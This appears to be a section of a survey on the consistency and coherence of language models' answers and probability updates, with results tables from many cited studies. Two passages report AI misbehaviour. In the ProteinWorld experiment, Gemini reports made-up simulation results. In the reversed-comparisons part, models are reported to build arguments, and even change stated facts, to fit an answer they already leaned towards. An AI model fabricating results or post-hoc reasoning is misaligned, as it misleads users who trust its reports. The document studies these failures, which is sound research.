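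### Scoring agreement between wordings

Paraphrase invariance means giving the same answer to differently worded questions that mean the same thing. A common score is the share of pairs of wordings that get the same answer. Suppose a researcher asks for the capital of Australia in five ways, and the model answers Canberra four times and Sydney once. Five wordings make ten pairs, and only the six Canberra pairs agree, so the model scores 60%. It would score 80% if the researcher counted how many wordings got the most common answer, and zero if all five had to match. Researchers use all of these scores, so percentages from different papers often can't be compared.

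A model can get a perfect consistency score by giving the same wrong answer every time, such as Sydney for the capital of Australia. *RoParQ* (2025), for example, takes the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the paraphrases of each question, averages it over all the questions, and reports the negative base-2 logarithm of that average, so halving the average adds 1 to the score. A model that got everything wrong would have a standard deviation of zero on every question, so its score would be infinite.

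Chance agreement also raises the score. If a model picks between yes and no at random, half of its pairs will agree. If it says yes to 90% of questions regardless of what they ask, 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, will agree. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). For the model that says yes 90% of the time, an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17.

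*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, an early large test built from 328 fill-in-the-blank sentence patterns for 38 relations. According to *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023), ParaRel's consistency score uses only relations with one correct answer per subject, and the model must choose from a fixed list of candidates. Every model Elazar and colleagues tested had poor consistency, although the results varied a lot between relations.

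Even the layout of a prompt can change the answer. Sclar and colleagues (2024) changed only the formatting and found that accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points, as Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Same Question, Different Answers*. Typical differences were smaller, and the models tested were from a much earlier generation.

### Rewording facts and sums

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models, the newest being GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family from 2025. They had GPT-4.1 mini paraphrase questions from four existing tests, and they turned off random sampling so that it couldn't cause differences in the results. The table shows some of the results for three of the tests: SimpleQA (hard factual questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and GSM8K (school maths problems). "Conflict" is the share of questions for which different wordings led to different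 results.

| Model | SimpleQA: correct | SimpleQA: conflict | TruthfulQA: correct | TruthfulQA: conflict | GSM8K: correct | GSM8K: conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38% | 30% | 76% | 21% | 94% | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 16% | 18% | 71% | 25% | 95% | 16% |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion parameters | 4% | 35% | 65% | 26% | 94% | 16% |
| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0% | 8% | 20% | 41% | 63% | 48% |
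| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 1% | 4% | 31% | 30% | 85% | 28% |

The Llama model scores as far more consistent than GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA only because it hardly ever tried to answer. In a smaller experiment on the same test, it declined 95% of the questions. Answers to the factual questions were graded "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted", so two different wrong answers count as agreement, and answering one wording but declining another counts as a conflict. The true rate of contradiction on these questions could therefore be higher or lower than the rate in the table.

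Average accuracy hides most of this instability because changes in opposite directions cancel out. The Qwen 3 model with 1.7 billion parameters got 16.9% of the TruthfulQA questions right in their original wording, and the same percentage when the researchers took its most common result across all the wordings. But the most common result differed from the original one for 23% of the questions.

Some of the conflicts may come from bad paraphrases. Human annotators checked about 1,250 pairs and confirmed that 92–98%, depending on the test, asked the same thing. If 5% of paraphrases changed the meaning and each question had five, about 23% of questions would have at least one bad paraphrase. A bad paraphrase won't always change the answer, and Faghih and colleagues reached the same conclusions with stricter checks. Still, the 15% conflict rate for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K probably overstates how often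 a faithful rewording changes the answer.

With random sampling turned off, a model always gives its most probable answer, but if two answers are nearly tied, any small change to the prompt can still switch which one it gives. To tell these near-ties from firm contradictions, researchers would need to sample each wording many times, or average over wordings as Potash did with probabilities.

Newer models sometimes contradict themselves even when the prompt doesn't change. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) asked models 270 computer security questions ten times each and counted a question as consistently answered if the ten responses mostly supported each other. GPT 5.5 answered 97% of the questions consistently, Gemini 3.1 94% and Claude 4.7 92%. In one of the inconsistent cases, Claude 4.7 said in one run that HTTPS, the protocol for secure websites, guarantees that the connection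 is encrypted and the domain is genuine, and in another that it guarantees only encryption.

For open-ended questions, rewording a prompt adds fairly little to the variation already seen when the same prompt is repeated. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) measured how similar 42 models' responses were on a scale where 1 means identical. The average was 0.821 for repeats of the same prompt and 0.781 across paraphrases. However, two long responses can be very similar overall and still disagree on a crucial fact.

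The facts a model gives can also depend on who is asking, much as irrelevant remarks about coffee and phone batteries changed GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) compared the facts models gave to users from different demographic groups. Grok-4, Grok-3 and GPT-5 were the most consistent, but newer and larger models weren't reliably better. For example, Claude Haiku 3.5 was more consistent than the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5.

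### Negated questions

Changing one word can also reverse the correct answer. In 2020, Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze asked early language models to complete pairs of sentences such as "Birds can ..." and "Birds cannot ...", and the models often gave the same word for both.

Making the models larger didn't help at first. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) asked two families of open models, GPT-neo and OPT, to complete negated sentences, and counted how often they produced a word that made the sentence false. The smallest GPT-neo model, with 125 million parameters, did best. The larger models had learned more facts, such as that ibuprofen is a medicine, and they completed sentences with those facts even when the sentence contained a "not".

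In "Beyond Positive Scaling", Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that as models got larger, their accuracy on negated questions could fall, fall and then rise, or rise throughout, depending on the model family and the prompt. Their explanation was that knowledge of the answers improves steadily with size, while the ability to handle negation stays poor across a wide range of sizes and then improves quickly.

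A simple calculation shows how this produces a dip. Suppose that each question has two possible answers, and that a model knows the answer to the plain question with probability *q* and takes account of the "not" with probability *n*. If these are independent, its accuracy on negated questions is

*qn* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *n*)

The second term covers cases where two mistakes cancel out. A small model with *q* = 0.55 and *n* = 0.05 gets about 46% right. A medium-sized model with *q* = 0.80 and the same *n* gets only 23%, because it usually gives the correct answer to the original question, which is the wrong answer to the negated one. A large model with 0.95 for both gets about 91%.

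Newer models usually handle a single "not" correctly but still struggle with several at once. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, April 2026) tested models on 350 simple questions and four variants of each. One base question gives the rule that the ground is wet if it is raining, adds that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. One variant asks whether the ground is *not* wet, and another asks "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?" A third replaces the rule with its contrapositive, "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining", which is logically equivalent. The table shows how often each model got the base question right, its score on each type of variant, and how often it got every question in a family (a base question and its four variants) right. Gu and Chen define a variant's score as the share of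 families in which the model got both the base question and that variant right. But some scores exceed the model's accuracy on the base questions, which is impossible under this definition, so they may instead be the model's accuracy on the variant alone.

| Model | Base question | Single negation | Double negation | Contrapositive | Passive voice | Whole family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 98.9% | 94.6% | 84.6% | 72.4% | 98.7% | 60.3% |
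| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 93.1% | 93.8% | 98.7% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 96.9% | 93.1% | 92.8% | 94.0% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 98.6% | 96.0% | 95.9% | 94.3% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 99.1% | 98.0% | 98.6% | 99.7% | 96.9% |

Gu and Chen describe the difference between the first and last columns as a gap between accuracy and consistency, but part of it comes from asking five questions instead of one. A model that got 97% of questions right, with its mistakes scattered at random, would get all five right 86% of the time, about the same as GPT-5.4. A model that gives the same wrong answer to every version also counts as inconsistent under this measure.

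GPT-5.4's mistakes were concentrated, though. It failed half of the families with nested negation but got every De Morgan family right (these test rules such as "not both" meaning "at least one is not"). GPT-5.4 mini is the clearest case of a real weakness, because it did almost perfectly when only the grammar changed but much worse when the logical form changed.

Some of the failures may come from ambiguous English rather than faulty logic. In everyday use, "Is it not correct that...?" often means "Surely it is correct that...?", and *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) warns that this form can encourage a model to agree with the questioner. Its questions mostly use "Is it false that...?" instead. Gu and Chen's question "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" could be read as suggesting that cats aren't mammals, and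 "No" would then be a sensible reply. The capital letters make the literal reading more likely but don't rule out the other.

When GPT-5.4 reasoned at length before answering, its score on nested negation rose from 50% to 94%, but its score on questions about "all" and "some" fell from 92% to 20%, so its overall score stayed at 86.6%. Gu and Chen traced the fall to 119 answers of "Cannot be determined", all of which they marked wrong. The fall may partly reflect a disagreement about logic. In modern formal logic, "all unicorns are white" is true if there are no unicorns, so it doesn't follow that some unicorns are white. If some of the questions ask whether a "some" statement follows from an "all" statement, "Cannot be determined" is a defensible answer to them.

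A model should give the same answer to a question and its double negation, but GPT-5.4 did not always do so. It answered "Cannot be determined" to 24 of the 50 base questions about "all" and "some" but to 38 of the 50 double negations. So in at least 14 families, it gave a definite answer to the plain question but answered "Cannot be determined" to the equivalent double negation.

### Combining claims with "and" and "or"

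In *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2024) extended these tests to claims joined by "and" or "or". They took facts from knowledge graphs, which are databases of simple relations, and asked models to judge single claims, their negations and the combined claims. The answer to a combined claim should follow from the answers to its parts.

As with probabilities, three answers can conflict even if every two of them are compatible. Take these claims and a model's answers to them:

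- An albatross is a bird. (True)
- An albatross lives at sea. (True)
- An albatross is a bird and lives at sea. (False)

Any two of the three answers could be right together. The first and second are compatible as they stand, the first and third would be if albatrosses lived on land, and the second and third would be if albatrosses weren't birds. But all three can't be right. The model could have given probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.45 without contradiction. If it had to answer "true" whenever the probability was above 0.5, it would have given exactly these answers. So inconsistent true-or-false answers don't always mean that the underlying probabilities are incoherent.

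Four of the eight ways to answer three such questions are consistent, so a model that answered at random would pass half of the time. A model that answered "false" to everything, or "true" to everything, would always pass. The same is true for "or". A model can therefore score high for consistency on "and" and "or" but have low accuracy, as in some of the results of Ghosh and colleagues.

Negation checks detect constant answers like these. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not an organism. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, takes this example from Ghosh and colleagues' work. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and GPT-5.4's 98.6% on single negations suggests that such simple contradictions have become rare.

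### Reversed comparisons

A question can also be reversed without using "not". A model that answers yes to both "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" contradicts itself, and so does one that answers no to both, unless X and Y are equal. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested 15 models on 4,834 such pairs of questions, which compared things like the lengths of books, the release dates of films and the locations of places. They removed pairs with ambiguous wording and told the models to reason step by step before answering.

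In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents and incorrectly answered no again. Over 200 attempts at each question, it answered no to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time.

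The researchers wanted to find systematic contradictions, not occasional slips. They asked each question ten times and counted a pair only if it met all of these conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two orders differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to the whole group of similar questions leaned towards yes or towards no by at least 5 points.
- The question it did worse on was one where that lean pointed to the wrong answer.

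| Model | Pairs with a systematic contradiction |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

These rates include both double yeses and double noes, and they are much lower than the rate at which a user would get contradictory answers. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on one order and 40% of the time on the other. The pair doesn't count because the gap is only 40 points, but someone who asked each question once would get the same answer to both 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4).

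Reasoning models did very well on this test, and the 0.04% rate amounts to only two pairs. But more reasoning didn't always help. When Arcuschin and colleagues raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking limit from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens, its rate of contradictory pairs rose slightly, because it invented reasons to answer yes or no to some questions it had previously declined for lack of information.

The researchers suspect that the models often lean towards an answer before they start reasoning and then produce arguments for it. Models sometimes gave different release dates for the same film, depending on which date supported the answer they were about to give. The researchers also found early evidence that this lean can be partly detected inside the model before the reasoning begins. They acknowledge that a different word order might instead lead a model to recall different facts, which then determine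 its answer. In that case, the answers would still contradict each other, but the written reasoning would accurately describe how the model reached them.

### Support from related facts

These tests all compare answers that logically constrain each other. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether a model that reliably gives a correct answer also gets related facts right. They asked a model which Brazilian was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. It always correctly answered Marcelo Viana, but changed its answer when other agents in the conversation agreed on Jacob Palis.

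They took 2,000 facts that don't change over time and gave each an average of about eight neighbours, which are related facts about the person or thing in the answer. A model's neighbourhood consistency on a fact is

*S* = *p* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × ... × *p*ₘ)^(1/*m*)

where *p* is how often the model answers the main question correctly, and *p*₁ to *p*ₘ are the same figures for its *m* neighbours. The second factor is a geometric mean, which a single bad answer can pull down a long way. A model that is always right about the main fact and right 100%, 90%, 80% and 50% of the time about four neighbours scores about 0.77. If it never gets the last one right, it scores zero.

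Xu and colleagues then looked only at facts that a model had answered correctly in all or nearly all of 30 attempts. These facts would seem secure in ordinary repeat testing. They compared the 35% of these facts with the highest neighbourhood scores to the 35% with the lowest. The table shows how far accuracy fell when the prompt included other agents who gave a wrong answer or discussed a misleading alternative.

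| Model | Fall for high-scoring facts | Fall for low-scoring facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion parameters | 16.0 points | 25.7 points |
| Qwen 3, 30 billion parameters | 17.6 points | 28.8 points |
| Qwen 3, reasoning version | 11.3 points | 22.6 points |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters | 18.7 points | 28.3 points |

The score therefore measures something that repeating the question does not. For Qwen 3, the difference was much larger at the extremes, where accuracy fell by 51 points on the lowest-scoring 5% of facts and by 12 points on the highest-scoring 5%. For its reasoning version, the difference was smaller at the extremes, where accuracy fell by 17 and 13 points. Each of these groups had at most 36 facts. The reasoning version's figures probably understate its difficulty with low-scoring facts, because it declined to answer more often on those facts and accuracy excludes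 refusals.

Neighbourhood consistency depends on whether a model answers related questions correctly, not on whether its answers contradict each other. A model that knows who held a post in 2012 but not where that person studied is missing a fact but hasn't contradicted itself. The score may also partly reflect how well known a subject is. Training data describes famous people and events many times, so models are likely to know more of the related facts and to be harder to talk out of the main one.

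## Updating on evidence within a conversation and agreement between conversations

A model that puts an event at 30% before reading a news report and at 63% afterwards hasn't contradicted itself, because it learned something in between. But coherence limits how far it can move. The new probability, called the posterior, has to follow from the old one (the prior) and from how likely the model considered the evidence if the event was true and if it was false (the likelihoods). Bayes' rule connects them:

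P(X given E) = P(X) × P(E given X) / [ P(X) × P(E given X) + P(not X) × P(E given not X) ]

### One update with numbers

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.3 to a machine having a certain fault. It also assigns a probability of 0.8 to a warning light coming on if the machine has the fault, and 0.2 if it doesn't. The probability of the fault and the light together is then 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the probability of the light without the fault is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. If the light comes on, the model's probability for the fault should rise to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63.

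If the model answers 45%, it has updated too little. The light is four times as likely with the fault as without it, so the odds of a fault should quadruple, from 3:7 to 12:7. An answer of 45% less than doubles them, so it conflicts with the model's own three numbers.

Llama 3.1 70B updated its beliefs too little when it played poker against a single opponent. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, compared 1,084 of its stated beliefs with two calculations, one based only on the cards and one that also used the opponent's actions. The model's beliefs were closer to the first, as if it had learned too little from the opponent's play. The difference was statistically clear but small, at 0.014 on a distance measure that cannot exceed 1.

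### The model's own priors and likelihoods

The poker experiment used outside calculations as its standard, so a model could do badly just by misjudging how people bet. To test coherence alone, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measured how far models' posteriors departed from Bayes' rule. As Filbry and colleagues describe the method, it multiplies the priors and likelihoods that the model itself gives for four hypotheses, and compares the result with the posterior using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a correct distribution *p* and a stated distribution *q*, one form of this measure is

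KL = Σ *p* ln(*p* / *q*)

The measure is zero when the two distributions are the same. In the machine example, an answer of 45% instead of 63% gives about 0.07, while an answer of 1% gives about 2.3, because the measure heavily penalises near-zero probabilities for outcomes that are still quite likely.

Chen and colleagues tried several ways of getting a model to use evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, and others seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb. Surprisingly, the rules of thumb often did better on the task itself. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong, and exact calculation with wrong numbers gives wrong answers. If a model believes that the warning light is 50 times as likely with the fault, when it is really four times as likely, Bayes' rule takes it from 30% to 96%. A timid update to 60% breaks the rule but ends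 up much closer to the correct 63%. So a model that under-updates may be partly correcting for overconfident likelihoods, and forcing it to obey Bayes' rule could make it less accurate. (The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, another measure of such updates, has mainly served to compare models of different sizes.)

The order of the evidence can matter too. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (Zhang, 2025) found that models systematically gave older evidence less weight, by an amount that differed between models. Suppose one test result quadruples the odds of the fault and another divides them by four. Together they should leave the probability at 30%. A model that gives the older result half its proper weight, changing the odds by a factor of two instead of four, ends up at 46% if the result that raises the odds came last and 18% if it came first. Discounting makes sense if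 the machine may have changed between the tests, but it is a mistake if both results are about the same fixed fact.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, 2026) tested seven models on evidence that arrived over several turns. Larger models were better at inferring the hidden structure behind the evidence but did not reliably make better predictions from it. Fine-tuning can teach a model to update on evidence, as Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes.

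### The martingale property

Coherence also requires a forecaster's present probability to equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by the chance of each. Statisticians call this the martingale property. A forecaster who says 30% today but expects to say 40% on average tomorrow already has a reason to say 40% today. In the warning light example, the model gives the light a 38% chance of coming on. The probability of a fault will rise to 63.2% if the light comes on and fall to 9.7% if it stays off. The weighted average is 0.38 × 63.2% + 0.62 × 9.7% = 30%, which matches the present probability.

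This is a weaker requirement than Bayes' rule. A model that always moved half as far as it should would go to 47% or 20%, and the weighted average would still be 30%. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) applies the same requirement, calling it the law of iterated expectation. The paper notes that a decision-maker can sincerely hold probabilities that aren't fully consistent, so failing the test doesn't prove that a model's stated beliefs are fake.

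*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses the martingale property to test whether models learn from examples in a prompt as a Bayesian would. It describes a drug company that is halfway through a trial of 100 patients and asks a model to generate data for the remaining 50. The generated data contain no new information about the drug, so on average they shouldn't change the model's prediction.

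For example, a forecaster who initially considers every possible bias of a coin equally likely, and then sees 6 heads in 10 flips, gives the next flip a 7/12 (58.3%) chance of heads. If the forecaster imagines that the next flip is heads, the chance of heads on the flip after that rises to 8/13. If they imagine tails, it falls to 7/13. The weighted average is (7/12 × 8/13) + (5/12 × 7/13) = 7/12, so imagining a flip doesn't change the forecast on average.

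Falck and colleagues ran three experiments of this artificial kind on Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The property held when the models generated a short run of data, but their predictions drifted over longer runs. The researchers call this drift "introspective hallucinations", because a model changes its prediction just by querying itself. The models' uncertainty also failed to shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires.

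These results are mainly of historical interest, since companies have replaced all four kinds of model. The test also depends on a model's ability to produce realistic random data, which the models in Arabi and colleagues' experiments did poorly. A model could therefore drift because the patients it generated were unrealistic, even if it would have updated sensibly on real ones.

### Answering the same question repeatedly

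Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, ran the test on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They told each of two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, to answer the same question repeatedly in one sequence, with its earlier answers in view. Because each question had only a few possible answers, they could read the exact probability of each answer at every step from the model's token probabilities.

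On commonsense questions, Llama's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues interpret this as the model reaching a coherent belief that it couldn't express at first. The probabilities settled sooner when the prompt included "seed answers", which the researchers collected by asking the question several times in the normal way. Fine-tuning the model to match its early probabilities to its later ones reduced the drift further.

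The accuracy figures count against the idea that the model was uncovering its real belief. Llama got 78% of the commonsense questions right when asked once in the normal way, but the distribution it settled into without seed answers got only 50%. With five seed answers it got 78% again, but those seed answers came from normal questioning. Stability may also be easier to achieve than it seems, because a model that copied its earlier answers in proportion to how often each had appeared would satisfy the martingale property exactly, whether or not those answers were correct. Kim and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop from the earlier answers causes the stability.

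More stable probabilities weren't always better calibrated. On the commonsense questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.107 with normal questioning, 0.197 with five seed answers, and 0.067 with seed answers and fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues point out that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian reasoning but doesn't ensure calibration.

### Stubborn or too easily moved

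A model's probability can also change while it reasons. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for a pattern in those changes. They had a second model read the reasoning and estimate the first model's belief at the start and at the end. They then fitted a straight line to the results:

change in belief = *M* × starting belief + constant

If the starting belief doesn't predict the direction of the change, the slope *M* should be close to zero. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones. With a slope of 0.2, for example, a belief that starts at 0.9 moves up by 0.16 more, on average, than one that starts at 0.1. He and colleagues call this pattern belief entrenchment. They found it in models from several companies, on forecasts, disputed moral and political opinions, and whether a conference would accept a paper. Where the correct answers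 were known, higher slopes were associated with less accurate beliefs.

Poor calibration can also produce a positive slope, so a positive slope doesn't always mean a model is ignoring evidence. Suppose a forecaster says 60% for events that happen 80% of the time, and 40% for events that happen 20% of the time. Good evidence will usually raise the first group of forecasts and lower the second, even if the forecaster interprets all of it correctly. The martingale property applies to the changes a forecaster expects, but real evidence may arrive more or less often than the forecaster expects.

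*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports the opposite problem. Reasoning models searched for the best candidate in a large set of combinations and received new results at each step. They seemed to discard most of their prior belief after the first set of results, but their later updates were more reasonable. The researchers measured the slope and also compared how much beliefs moved with how much uncertainty fell. If movement is the squared change in a probability *p* and uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), a coherent forecaster's movement equals the reduction in uncertainty on average. In the machine example, both are 0.067. Movement that exceeds the reduction in uncertainty is a sign of over-reaction.

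The two findings are compatible because the tasks were different. The models in the biochemical task received new data, while many of the models that He and colleagues tested received only their own arguments or those of a copy of themselves. A model can keep its position when it has only its own arguments to consider and still give too much weight to a new measurement.

### Updating without reasoning, with reasoning and with code

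Filbry and colleagues compared models' updates with Bayes' rule in two games. In the first, 20 Questions, the model asks yes-or-no questions to identify a hidden animal. At each step, they asked the model how well each candidate animal fitted all the answers so far. They calculated what that judgment should have been from the model's separate judgments of each answer. For example, a model that gives a candidate 0.9 on the first answer and 0.8 on the second should give it a combined weight of 0.72, before rescaling so that all the candidates' weights sum to 1. Like Chen and colleagues, they tested the model against its own numbers.

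The second game, ProteinWorld, has a correct posterior that doesn't depend on the model's opinions. The prompt describes invented proteins and gives the exact probability distribution of every attribute. The model then sees test results and has to say how likely each protein is. In one example with four initially equally likely proteins, a test returned −1.47. This value had a probability density of 0.354 for Xylocorein and 0.012 for Nebulase, and it practically ruled out the other two. The correct probabilities were therefore 96.7% for Xylocorein and 3.3% for Nebulase.

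Without reasoning, Google's Gemma 4 31B gave 64.3% and 35.7%. It gave the higher probability to the right option, but it treated evidence of 29 to 1 as if it were less than 2 to 1. When allowed to reason, it wrote out each density, applied Bayes' rule and got exactly 96.7% and 3.3%.

The full experiments, in which Filbry and colleagues ran each game 40 times with five open models, gave similar results. Without reasoning, all five models diverged from Bayes' rule after only a few pieces of evidence. By the end, the probability they gave the right answer was at least 30 percentage points lower than that given by a Bayesian program that chose its own questions or tests. Three of the models supported reasoning. With it, the KL divergence on ProteinWorld fell to nearly zero, and Gemma 4 31B matched the Bayesian program. On 20 Questions, Gemma's updates stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.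 The remaining errors on ProteinWorld were mostly arithmetic mistakes or cases where the model ran out of space before finishing. Models also used thousands of tokens to recheck answers that were already right.

The ProteinWorld comparison is less confounded than the one for 20 Questions. In 20 Questions, Filbry and colleagues read probabilities from the tokens of non-reasoning models but asked reasoning models to state theirs, so some of the improvement may come from the change in elicitation.

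They then made ProteinWorld harder by having the attributes depend on each other in complicated ways, so no simple formula gave the posterior. The standard solution is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws many random examples and averages the results. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to one of these problems.

| Protein | Correct | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
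|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

With reasoning alone, Gemini set up the problem correctly and worked out that it needed a simulation. It couldn't run one, but it described drawing the samples and reported made-up results, which gave a protein a probability of 85% when the correct figure was 26%. Google provides only a summary of Gemini's reasoning, so the full text might have shown more calculation. Gemma acknowledged that it couldn't run code and used a rough approximation instead of inventing results.

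When Filbry and colleagues told Gemini not to simulate, it reasoned from the average value of each attribute and ruled out two proteins that were still quite likely. This error is hard to undo because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a probability of zero stays zero. When Gemini could run code, it wrote a correct simulation with a million samples per protein and came very close to the right answer. Over the full set of harder problems, it matched the Bayesian program.

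Filbry and colleagues also revisited BED-LLM, a system that uses a model only for narrow judgments and combines them outside the model. Three recent reasoning models did about as well at 20 Questions as the system did when they handled the whole process themselves. But a model can be good at identifying the animal without having coherent probabilities. ProteinWorld shows that reasoning models can do the calculation when they are given all the likelihoods. A forecaster of a blockade or an election would have to judge the likelihoods too, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that models judge them badly.

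### Keeping to a secret choice

In these games, all the evidence was in the conversation. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tested whether a model can stick to a choice that isn't written there. They reversed the roles in 20 Questions, so that the model secretly picked one of ten numbers or ten named things and another model tried to guess it. After each turn, they copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which item it had picked, so the question couldn't influence the main game. The table shows how often the answer changed from one turn to the next.

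| Model | Numbers | Numbers, with reasoning | Things | Things, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | – | 23% | – |
| Seed 1.6 | 17% | 29% | 11% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 38% | 54% | 38% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 71% | 12% | 33% |

Almost every game included at least one change. Luo and colleagues set the models to always choose their most probable answer, so random sampling doesn't explain the changes, except possibly in some reasoning versions where they couldn't do this. Claude's 100% is odd, since even a model that picked a number at random each time would sometimes repeat itself.

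A model can change its secret choice during a guessing game without contradicting itself. If it switches from a polar bear to a panda, its earlier answers are still consistent as long as they are true of both. DeepSeek contradicted its earlier answers in 81% of the number games without reasoning and in 29% with it, even though its secret number changed more often with reasoning. Fine-tuning a Qwen model reduced changes of its secret number from 37% to 14% of turns, but the model still contradicted itself in every game.

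These models probably never made a lasting choice. The model rereads the conversation at each turn, and if no number is mentioned there, it has to work out again which one it might have picked. A reasoning model can write its choice in its reasoning, but many services delete that reasoning before the next turn. Luo and colleagues report that the choice stays fixed if the conversation includes it.

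### Contradictions between conversations

The lack of a written record could also explain why models contradict themselves more when each question is asked in a separate conversation. Filbry and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B on three rules, and wrote ten groups of questions for each. Two were the complement and paraphrase rules. The third was that a probability must not rise as the threshold rises, and its questions used series of six thresholds, such as Russia controlling at least 70%, 75% or 80% of Donbas.

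When they asked each question in a separate conversation, they could construct a Dutch book in more than half of the groups for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the related questions in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one group in 30 for Gemma. They conclude that the models know the rules but lack "a persistent common representation" to apply them to.

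The results for pairs of opposites are the best evidence that the models can apply the rules of probability. A model can pass a paraphrase check by repeating its last number, and a threshold check by never raising it. To pass the complement check on a pair of opposites, it has to subtract its first answer from 100%, unless that answer was 50%. Gemini and Gemma could evidently do this.

It is less certain that a lack of shared state caused the failures between separate conversations, because chance could also have produced many of them. Filbry and colleagues sampled the models' answers randomly and counted any deviation, however small, as a violation. Suppose a model's estimate for an event is 40%, but its answer is 35%, 40% or 45% with equal chance, and its answer for the opposite is 55%, 60% or 65% with equal chance. The answers would break the complement rule two thirds of the time, even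 though the underlying estimates are consistent. In a single conversation, the first answer would be in the context, so the model could match it. Of the 16 contradictions that Filbry and colleagues list as examples, 13 are of 10 percentage points or less.

Random variation between runs doesn't explain all of the inconsistency. In Andrews and Sarkar's tests, GPT-OSS-120B rarely changed its answers from run to run, yet those answers still contradicted each other. In Yuan and colleagues' system, pooling runs removed less than half of the squared error.

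If models contradict themselves because they lack a shared state, they should be more consistent when every conversation contains the same information. Potash's experiment supports this. His prompts contained all the evidence, and the models' probabilities for the hidden causes added up to nearly 1 across separate conversations. For a question about Taiwan, by contrast, each conversation relies on what the model recalls about China, and a different wording may lead it to recall different facts. But GPT-OSS-120B's apparent miscounts of the same table of returns suggest that having the same information isn't always enough.

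Coherence doesn't require memory either. A program that looked up every answer in one fixed table of probabilities would be coherent across any number of conversations. All of a model's conversations use the same trained parameters, which could in principle serve as such a table. The contradictions suggest that they don't, at least for forecasts like these, and that the model instead makes a new estimate each time.

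A better test would repeat each question in many separate conversations and average the answers, which would remove most of the chance variation. It could also add the same written summary of the relevant facts, without any probabilities, to every conversation. If the summary removed most of the contradictions that remained after averaging, that would be good evidence for the shared-state explanation. Filbry and colleagues used only ten groups of questions per rule and reported no repeats, so their results can't distinguish that explanation from chance.

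## Whether incoherence shrinks with model size, training and reasoning

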